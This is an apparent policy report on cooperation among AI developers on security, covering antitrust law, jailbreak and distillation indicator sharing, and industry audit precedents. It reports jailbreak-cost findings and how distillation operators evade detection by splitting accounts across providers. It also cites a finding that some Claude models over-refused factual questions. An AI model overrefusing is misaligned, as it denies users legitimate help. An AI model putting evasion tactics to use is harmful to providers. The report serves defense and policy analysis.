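The lawyers' incentives make this plausible. A lawyer who approves a conversation with a rival may get the blame if a plaintiff sues for triple damages. If the lawyer refuses and a thief then robs the rival because nobody warned it, hardly anyone will connect the theft to the refusal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

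The Institute was too pessimistic about formal arrangements, since the six companies signed their agreement the following year even though the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI security and had just withdrawn their general guidelines. It was more accurate about ordinary employees. In mid-2026, Just Security still found the law too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies. The time legal review takes can also discourage busy researchers from asking permission. The problem may be worse at startups, which have fewer lawyers and less time to spare.

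This caution seems excessive for ordinary attack warnings, which the 2015 Act protects. Lawyers have better reasons to hesitate over capabilities of concern and distillation. According to the Forum's director, antitrust worries had kept members from even discussing countermeasures to distillation as of June 2026.

### What rivals fear from each other

Clearer law would not make the companies trust each other. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum gives no examples of members withholding information, and most of their more specific fears have to be inferred from the companies' incentives.

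A company that reports an intrusion reveals its own failure to its closest competitors, and it can hardly stay anonymous in a group of six. The report may also reach one of its investors, since Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

Members also have to worry about leaks. A collection of working jailbreaks is valuable to attackers, and each additional company that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. If each of the six has a 2% chance of leaking the collection in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Adding a seventh company with a 15% chance would raise the total to 1 − 0.98⁶ × 0.85, or about 25%.

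The sharing channel therefore has its own weakest-link problem, because a badly protected company needs warnings most but is also the riskiest to tell. One solution is to give such a company less sensitive material, such as malicious addresses and instructions for fixing vulnerabilities, and withhold working jailbreaks. That would be enough to defend against many intrusions, but a developer often needs examples of a jailbreak to train its model to resist it.

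Cooperation can also make it easier for companies to poach each other's staff. A security engineer who explains a defense to rivals also shows them how skilled they are, and an engineer who changes employers keeps what they know regardless of any sharing agreement. It would be legally risky for the companies to agree not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees.

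Contributions are likely to be unequal even if no company is deliberately free-riding. Companies with more users see more attempts at misuse, and companies with large cloud businesses see attacks on many other organizations. The company with the most advanced model will often discover a dangerous capability first, so it would keep giving its competitors early news of what is possible and get older news in return. If a company never contributes, the others cannot easily tell whether it is withholding reports or has found nothing.

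Export controls are another concern. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A developer could share most attack warnings without difficulty, but it might hesitate to send attack code or details of an unreleased model to a team whose members' nationalities it does not know.

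The controls can also affect the reporting company's own products. Just Security reports that the government used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A developer that tells competitors about a serious weakness in its model risks one of them telling officials, because a competitor would gain customers if the government restricted the model. The Forum's plan to share information with government partners could make members more cautious for the same reason, unless they control which reports officials see.

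A member with weak security has reasons to keep quiet about it. If it asks how to detect a kind of intrusion that the others learned to stop years ago, it reveals how far behind it is. The others may then share less information with it, and its customers or investors may find out. The agreement lets members use warnings to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so a weak member can still benefit without admitting anything. However, it then has to work out the repairs by itself, and it may lack the staff to do so.

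### Whether warnings reach the weakest developers

Forum membership does not guarantee strong protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for less than $300.

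SpaceXAI was not a member of the Forum, but Google had helped found it and had signed the agreement 16 months earlier. The tests concerned misuse, so they do not show how well either company protects its weights from theft. It is also unclear whether any of the successful jailbreaks resembled ones that members had already shared. Still, Google's result suggests that access to other companies' warnings is not enough to bring every member's safeguards up to the level of the best. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that other developers already use, which would give companies with weaker safeguards specific measures to copy.

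The agreement does even less for SpaceXAI and the smaller developers outside the Forum, which could gain access mainly through the planned pilot. The Forum could let companies join the sharing agreement without becoming full members, which would bring it closer to the open membership of the energy industry's program. These companies would have to follow the rules on confidentiality and use, but would not have to pay for three years of the Forum's other work.

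Three of the largest members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch their own AI safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Three companies may find it easier to trust each other than six would, but standards that only they wrote might suit smaller developers poorly.

For now, outsiders benefit mainly from what the Forum publishes. It described its members' basic security practices in 2024 and issued guidance on securing AI agents in June 2026. Its new framework for cyber jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares to the standard scoring system for software flaws, rates each one on four points:

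- how much it adds to what an attacker can do
- how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover.

The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until December 21. A small developer can use the scale to decide which known jailbreaks to fix first, but cannot see the collections members have exchanged.

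## Attempts to detect distillation campaigns jointly

In adversarial distillation, the copier asks a model a very large number of questions and collects the answers, which requires no break-in, unlike the intrusions that Forum members warn each other about. Distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics commonly distill commercial models for research, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner, who runs a research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that people mostly accept such research unless it aims to produce a commercial competitor.

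### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers can go through a reseller, which runs large numbers of fraudulent accounts. The developer picks a skill, such as writing software, and sends thousands of prompts that exercise it. It can train its own model on the answers, or have Claude grade that model's attempts. Sometimes the developer has Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes richer training material.

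Distillation is detectable from the pattern across many prompts, since no single prompt is enough to identify the operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. A bank employee might write the same prompt, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts indicate distillation.

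Operators try to hide this pattern. One reseller network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Some traffic reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic probably knows less about who is sending the requests.

Operators also divide the work among providers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory, states that Chinese developers do this so that no single provider detects them. If one route closes, their software switches to another. They also use aggregators, services that offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure details about the user.

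According to the advisory, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, is not a Forum member, so even a complete comparison among members would miss part of those campaigns.

### Three disclosures in February 2026

Google and OpenAI disclosed distillation attempts on February 12, and Anthropic followed on February 23.

| Company | Developers it named | Accounts | Exchanges |
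|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Not given | More than 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | More than 16 million |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributed distillation attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. The campaign it described tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the attempt in real time.

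In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI alleged that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through disguised third-party routers, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI also alleged, in a passage Just Security quoted, that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account, counting more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Across all three campaigns, the average account sent nearly 700 prompts, about as many as a busy programmer might send in a few weeks.

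The disclosures give different impressions of who is most responsible. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. OpenAI may have concentrated on DeepSeek because Congress already knew the name. The difference could also arise if each company saw only the traffic on its own servers. The September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named.

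These figures come from companies that describe themselves as victims. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) noted that Google's report was a self-assessment and called its talk of theft "somewhat loaded".

It is also uncertain how much distillation helps. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies do it, but doubts that it is the main reason they keep up with American ones. Distilled answers are training data for one stage of a longer process, and Chinese researchers also have their own ideas. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, suspects a closer connection between distillation and Chinese companies' progress. He told a House subcommittee in June that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months while a large market for distillation developed (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee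 on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

### A campaign that no single provider would notice

Suppose three providers each add up the weekly prompts from accounts they can link by a shared payment card or network, and investigate any group that sends more than 100,000. An operator wants 240,000 answers a week about repairing software, so it buys 400 accounts at each provider and sends 200 prompts a week from each account.

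| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Prompts per week | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 |
| Above 100,000? | No | No | No | Yes |

Each provider could lower its threshold to 60,000 prompts, but this would also flag universities, software companies and other honest customers that send a lot of prompts. If each provider has 40 honest groups that send between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts, its investigators would have to examine 41 groups to find one distillation campaign.

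The providers can avoid most of that work by comparing account indicators. Each gives a clean team coded versions of the payment and network details for its 41 groups. Only three groups appear on all three lists: the operator and two consultancies that test competing models for their clients. Each provider then reads a sample of those groups' prompts. The consultancies' prompts vary, while the operator's all follow one template. Each provider examines three groups instead of 41 and finds a campaign it would have missed.

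Matching accounts by payment card or network works only if the operator reuses them across providers. A careful operator would use different ones at each provider, and the companies would then have to compare behavior or prompts. Operators have not always been this careful. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronized patterns, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees.

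A fourth provider outside the exchange could be worse off, because the operator would probably move there after the other three banned it. The fourth provider would then receive all 240,000 prompts, but would notice them only if it was watching for such groups. A small developer with no staff to build a detection system would benefit most from receiving the others' list.

The government may also hold information that no provider has. In April the White House said it planned to tell American AI companies what it knew about foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

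### What the shared indicators could reveal

Just Security reported that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed four kinds of information that companies could usefully share. All four can reveal something about a company's customers or business.

| Indicator | Use in detection | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as coded card numbers and sign-up dates | Links accounts that one operator opened at several companies | Who a rival's customers are |
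| Network origins | Identify the servers that resellers use | Where customers are, and which cloud platforms bring in business |
| Behavior patterns, such as timing and volume | Help to recognize an operator that has changed its accounts | Which abilities customers use most, and how the provider detects abuse |
| Hashed prompts | Show that several companies received the same prompt, without showing its text | What a customer is working on, if a rival guesses the prompt |

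A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Identical texts produce identical codes, and nobody can run the calculation backward to recover the text. But a rival can guess a text, such as an instruction it thinks a large bank uses, hash it, and check whether the codes match. The clean team can prevent this by keeping the coded lists to itself and having the companies add a secret key to the calculation.

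A more serious weakness is that changing one word in a prompt produces a completely different hash, so simple hashes would miss the variations Anthropic described. Companies could hash shorter fragments or describe the template the prompts follow, but either would reveal more of what customers wrote.

Network addresses are less reliable for identifying distillation than for identifying a break-in. A reseller's server may carry requests from both honest customers and a distiller, so a company that blocks the server's address cuts off both. Account details are probably the most useful indicators for linking a campaign across providers, but sharing them also comes closest to sharing a customer list. A warning can omit what the customer paid and how much it bought in total, because recipients don't need either figure to search their own records.

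### Sharing in April and caution in June

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

Meserole described more limited cooperation to the subcommittee on June 4. He said the information needed to counter distillation was spread among many companies. He also said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

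These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Bloomberg wrote about detection, not countermeasures, and a company can send a rival suspicious addresses without discussing how either of them finds distillers. Meserole also spoke only for the Forum, so his answer does not rule out direct exchanges between companies. Six weeks before Bloomberg's story, Anthropic had said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It had also identified some operators partly because industry partners had seen them on their own platforms.

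Toner's testimony of April 22 supports a middle position. She said that companies shared some information about distillation under the 2015 Act, but that their legal departments recommended limiting it. She relied on Bloomberg's story for the sharing, so she does not independently confirm it. Her account of the lawyers' advice is new evidence, but it is secondhand because it came from private conversations.

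The amount of sharing is still unknown, since neither Bloomberg's sources nor Meserole said how many indicators the companies exchanged or whether these included account details. Each side also had reasons for what it emphasized. The companies wanted to look active. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

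Most likely, the companies were exchanging some indicators by the spring, were wary of discussing detection methods, and had not agreed on a joint response through the Forum. Just Security's statement that American companies "are not collaborating" to stop distillation and Bloomberg's headline are therefore both overstated.

Whatever information the developers exchanged did not end distillation. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, yet the September advisory states that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from a later model, Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi K3. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated. There might have been even more distillation without the sharing, but no public data would show it.

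The advisory also urged companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. The FBI, which helped issue the advisory, is part of the Justice Department, but the department's Antitrust Division had not given companies guidance on such comparisons by that summer. The carmakers faced a similar contradiction in the 1960s.

### From a warning to a joint ban

American courts have ruled on both kinds of cooperation in older industries. Around 1920, a builder could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some builders reserved the full amount for a job from each of several manufacturers. If the price rose, they took delivery from all of them and used the surplus elsewhere. Each manufacturer saw only an ordinary order, much as an AI provider sees only its own share of a campaign. The manufacturers began reporting these contracts to each other through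 their trade association, and the government sued.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers because sharing information to prevent fraud was not an unlawful restraint of trade. The association also circulated lists of customers who were behind on their payments, but the Court found no proof of an understanding about how to treat those customers. When the Court ruled against cardboard box makers in 1969, it distinguished the earlier case because the cement manufacturers had been protecting themselves from fraud. The cement case is therefore a good precedent for warnings about operators who use false names, but it is less helpful for warnings about a customer who uses its real name and breaks only a rule against building competing models.

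Dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild of America complained that other manufacturers copied their designs and sold the copies cheaply, so they agreed not to supply shops that stocked copies. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful in 1941. It said that the boycott would not have been justified even if every state treated the copying as a legal wrong, and that the FTC had been right not to hear evidence about the harm copying did.

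A joint ban on distillers would closely resemble the guild's boycott, although it would fall on the copiers themselves rather than on shops. Courts have also become slower to condemn joint refusals to deal. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), they have been more likely to apply the per se rule if the group has market power or controls something other companies need to compete. The leading developers might well meet that test. They could reply that a competitor can train a good model without their models' answers, or use models that anyone may download.

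| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| A warns B and C about a group of accounts | Usually lawful, if the warning leaves out prices and sales |
| B and C check their own records, and each applies its own terms | Lawful, because each decides alone |
| A asks B and C to ban the accounts, and both do so that day without checking | A court might infer an agreement |
| All three agree that a ban by one is a ban by all | Probably a group boycott |

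A court can infer an agreement even if nobody formally accepts a proposal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain asked eight film distributors to impose restrictions on other cinemas, sending them all the same letter, which showed that the others had received it. The distributors imposed the restrictions, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired. A developer can reduce this risk by sending evidence without asking the recipients to act on it, and the recipients can reduce it by recording their own reasons for any ban.

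Security teams would have good reason to want more coordination than sharing warnings. If developer A bans an operator on Monday, the operator's software may move the traffic to developer B before B has read the warning. Banning the accounts at the same moment would work better, but an agreement on timing is also an agreement about how to treat a customer. A could reduce the antitrust risk by telling the others when it plans to act and leaving them to decide for themselves.

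A joint ban would often add little to separate ones, since most providers have their own reasons to stop a company from copying their models. The exception is a provider that needs the money, because a distiller may pay for millions of answers. An agreement would reduce weakest-link risk by forcing that provider to give up the customer, but taking away the provider's choice would also make the agreement a boycott.

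The 2015 Act would protect many warnings if distillation counted as a cybersecurity threat. Google's February report makes that harder to argue because it states that distillation attacks typically do not threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services", wording very close to the Act's definition of such a threat. Google was reassuring ordinary users, not interpreting the statute, but a plaintiff could still quote the report to argue that the Act does not cover distillation.

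Toner wants the Justice Department to explain how companies should interpret the Act, but such guidance would not bind the states. Attorneys general from 11 states had already commented on the planned federal guidelines for collaboration between competitors, according to Wiley Rein's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026).

### Whether security is a pretext for blocking cheaper rivals

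China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

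The ministry has an obvious interest in saying this, but the complaint has some merit. Under providers' terms, whether a prompt is allowed depends on its purpose, so a professor may send the same prompts that a startup is barred from using to build a competing model. Models built partly by distillation can also be useful and cheap. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the June hearing that American companies use Chinese models because they are the best-performing ones that anyone can download and adapt. If the leading providers jointly cut off a source of training data for such models, the providers' customers might pay more.

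ProMarket, an American publication about competition policy, warned that a defensive coalition around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model must not become "a front for an illegal cartel". It suggested that the companies ask for a business review letter.

The developers' best reply is that they object to deception, since a competitor can train its own model without opening thousands of accounts under false names. They can also argue that a developer has less reason to spend heavily on training if others can copy the result cheaply. Courts often accept preventing this kind of free-riding as a benefit to competition. Another reason, from Meserole, is that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so the copy may help an attacker whom the original would have refused. The public may care most about that danger, but after *Professional Engineers* it would carry little weight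 in court.

This reply justifies sharing evidence of fraud much better than a joint ban. Developers could strengthen it by limiting their warnings to signs of deception, such as false identities, and applying the same test to American and Chinese customers. A startup that sent many similar prompts under its own name would then stay off the shared list, though any provider could still ban it alone. Toner warns that measures against distillation will probably flag some legitimate customers. If the providers banned accounts jointly, one company's mistake could cut such a customer off from all the leading models.

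## Security audits between competitors, from nuclear power to AI labs

Warnings help a developer recognize an attacker, but it may not know what is wrong with its own defenses until someone inspects them. Companies in nuclear power, banking and chemicals have each tried to raise standards at the weakest companies in their industry after a disaster at one hurt the others, with very different results.

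### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public blamed the whole industry. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor in the United States joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident at any plant could have closed all the others too.

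About every two years, an INPO team of roughly 20 people spends up to two weeks at a plant. Some are INPO staff and others are engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch the operators work, interview staff and check how well the plant maintains its equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), tells its owner what to fix, and can send experts to help.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its plant ratings or inspection reports. It gives some reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Operators can therefore speak fairly openly to inspectors. But chief executives learn each other's ratings at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose companies that plant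 puts at risk.

This peer pressure has limits. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and the regulator shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure removed executives only after the shutdown, when it sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing report on its top management. The company's president and chairman both left in 1988.

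Reactor owners also face financial pressure. They buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own together. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so careless owners pay more. Owners can also lose money through another owner's carelessness, because federal law makes all of them contribute to compensation if damages from an accident at any American reactor exceed the first layer of liability insurance.

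American reactors have improved a great deal since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Researchers can't easily tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the regulator tightened its rules in the same years. Davis and Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% gain in reactors' operating efficiency to deregulation and mergers. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, although INPO and the regulator had both been inspecting the plant for years.

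The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is weaker evidence about competitors than it appears, because most of its members were local monopolies for its first two decades. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio how to run a reactor, but an AI developer might lose customers by teaching a competitor.

### SWIFT after the Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks compete, but they send payment orders over a shared network, SWIFT. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT access to send 35 orders, for almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million was sent to the Philippines and disappeared. SWIFT carried the orders because they looked genuine; nobody had broken into its central systems.

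SWIFT could not secure thousands of banks itself, so it started a program to make them secure their own systems. In 2017 it published 16 mandatory security controls and 11 advisory ones. Each bank had to submit a yearly statement, called an attestation, of whether it complied. Other banks that do business with it can ask to see the attestation, then decide whether to accept its payment orders, limit them or check them more carefully. SWIFT also reserved the right to report banks to their supervisors if they failed to attest or comply.

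At first each bank assessed its own security. Since 2021 an independent assessor has had to support each bank's attestation, though the assessor can be a separate department of the same bank. This arrangement is much cheaper than an INPO visit and works for thousands of members, but a bank's own auditors may be too lenient.

By the end of 2017, 89% of SWIFT's customers, carrying 99% of its traffic, had attested. The other 11% sent few messages, but a thief would have been most interested in them, since the Bangladesh theft needed only one poorly protected bank. Thieves were still active in February 2018, when they sent orders for nearly $2 million from City Union Bank in India. No good public estimate exists of how many thefts the program prevented.

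### Responsible Care and the members who improved more slowly

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For the first decade they reported on their own progress without any required outside checks, and the association relied on encouragement rather than penalties.

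*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic releases to compare members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies could apparently benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

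Later research by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, but their companion study of accidents found that membership reduced accidents by more than half. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, even a weak program might get AI developers to fix flaws that threaten their own business, but not to spend enough to protect everyone else from the harm a theft could cause.

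### What makes a weak member improve

| | INPO | SWIFT | Responsible Care, first decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Outside team with experts from other companies | The bank itself at first, later an independent assessor | The company itself |
| Who sees the result | The plant, other chief executives, the insurer | Other banks, on request | Mainly the association |
| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Lost or restricted business | Almost none |
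| Authority behind it | A regulator that can close the plant | Bank supervisors | No regulator enforced the codes |

The chemical program fell short on every feature in the table, so its failure doesn't show which feature matters most. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. SWIFT's example suggests that the inspector need not be a peer if someone who can withhold business sees the results. INPO's example suggests that results can stay secret from the public if the people who see them have a reason to care. AI developers care about each other's security, but they have no shared insurer and don't send each other payments that they could refuse. Pressure to improve security would have to come from customers, investors, insurers or officials.

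### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released, and they published the results that August. They tested the models through the standard developer API, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

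The exchange showed that rivals can find faults in each other's work and publish them without a lawsuit. The results came out despite a commercial dispute between the two companies. Shortly before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing.

However, the companies tested only each other's models. Neither looked at the other's networks, staff screening, data centers or protection of model weights. The antitrust risk was low because the models were already on sale and the findings were public. A security inspector, by contrast, needs to see things that no customer sees and cannot publish most of what they find.

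### Audits under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists:

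1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Like INPO's practice of going straight to the chief executive, the fourth layer makes it hard for a middle manager to hide a bad report. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

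The companies agreed on deadlines in December. By December 31, each is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for finishing an audit. The companies have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's, so an auditor hired this month may not know what to audit.

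The controls cover what a model can do, including dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and whether it breaks into other systems, but they don't clearly cover whether a thief could copy the weights. This is a bigger problem for weakest-link risk, because an auditor could pass a company whose model behaves perfectly but whose weights sit on a badly protected server.

Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, so the six auditors could use different standards, and a developer with something to hide would prefer a lenient auditor. But the arrangement carries little antitrust risk, because each company hires for itself and nothing obliges it to show the report to a rival. The signatories' promise to meet regularly to set standards needs more care, since the carmakers were sued in 1969 despite federal encouragement.

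The accord includes SpaceX, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, have not signed it, and neither have the small developers.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A standards body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could make audits comparable. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were discussing it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. They are separate from that month's talks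 on slowing AI.

The fullest account of the plan for SAFA is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and specify how companies should keep their existing promises. It would also accredit auditors, making it harder for a weak developer to seek out a lenient one. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's testing center, or who could join.

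SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers, but would be weaker. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals from its decisions. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor, and Stan (2026) found in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its founders had not set out its enforcement powers.

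The founders originally wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order stalled after opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first, 李 reported. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, writes that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, thinks independent standard-setting and auditing would be better than a regulator under White House control. Gadinis may be right about political interference, but INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that a private inspector needs the backing of a regulator.

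By early December 2026 SAFA's founders had not publicly announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face its first round of assessments, but they might later if their models became capable enough. Their exclusion would lower their costs now but could leave them without a certificate that customers had come to expect.

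### When a standard becomes an illegal exclusion

Three Supreme Court cases explain what Gomez could complain about in court.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company twice submitted its ceramic gas burner to the American Gas Association for a seal of approval, and the association refused both times. The company alleged that its competitors influenced the tests, which followed no objective standard, and that gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. The alleged refusal to supply gas went further than a bad grade, which would have hurt sales but left the burner usable.

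In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. Pacific still had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competing. An expelled shop could buy its supplies elsewhere. Similarly, a small AI developer could probably manage without a security certificate unless large customers or the government required one.

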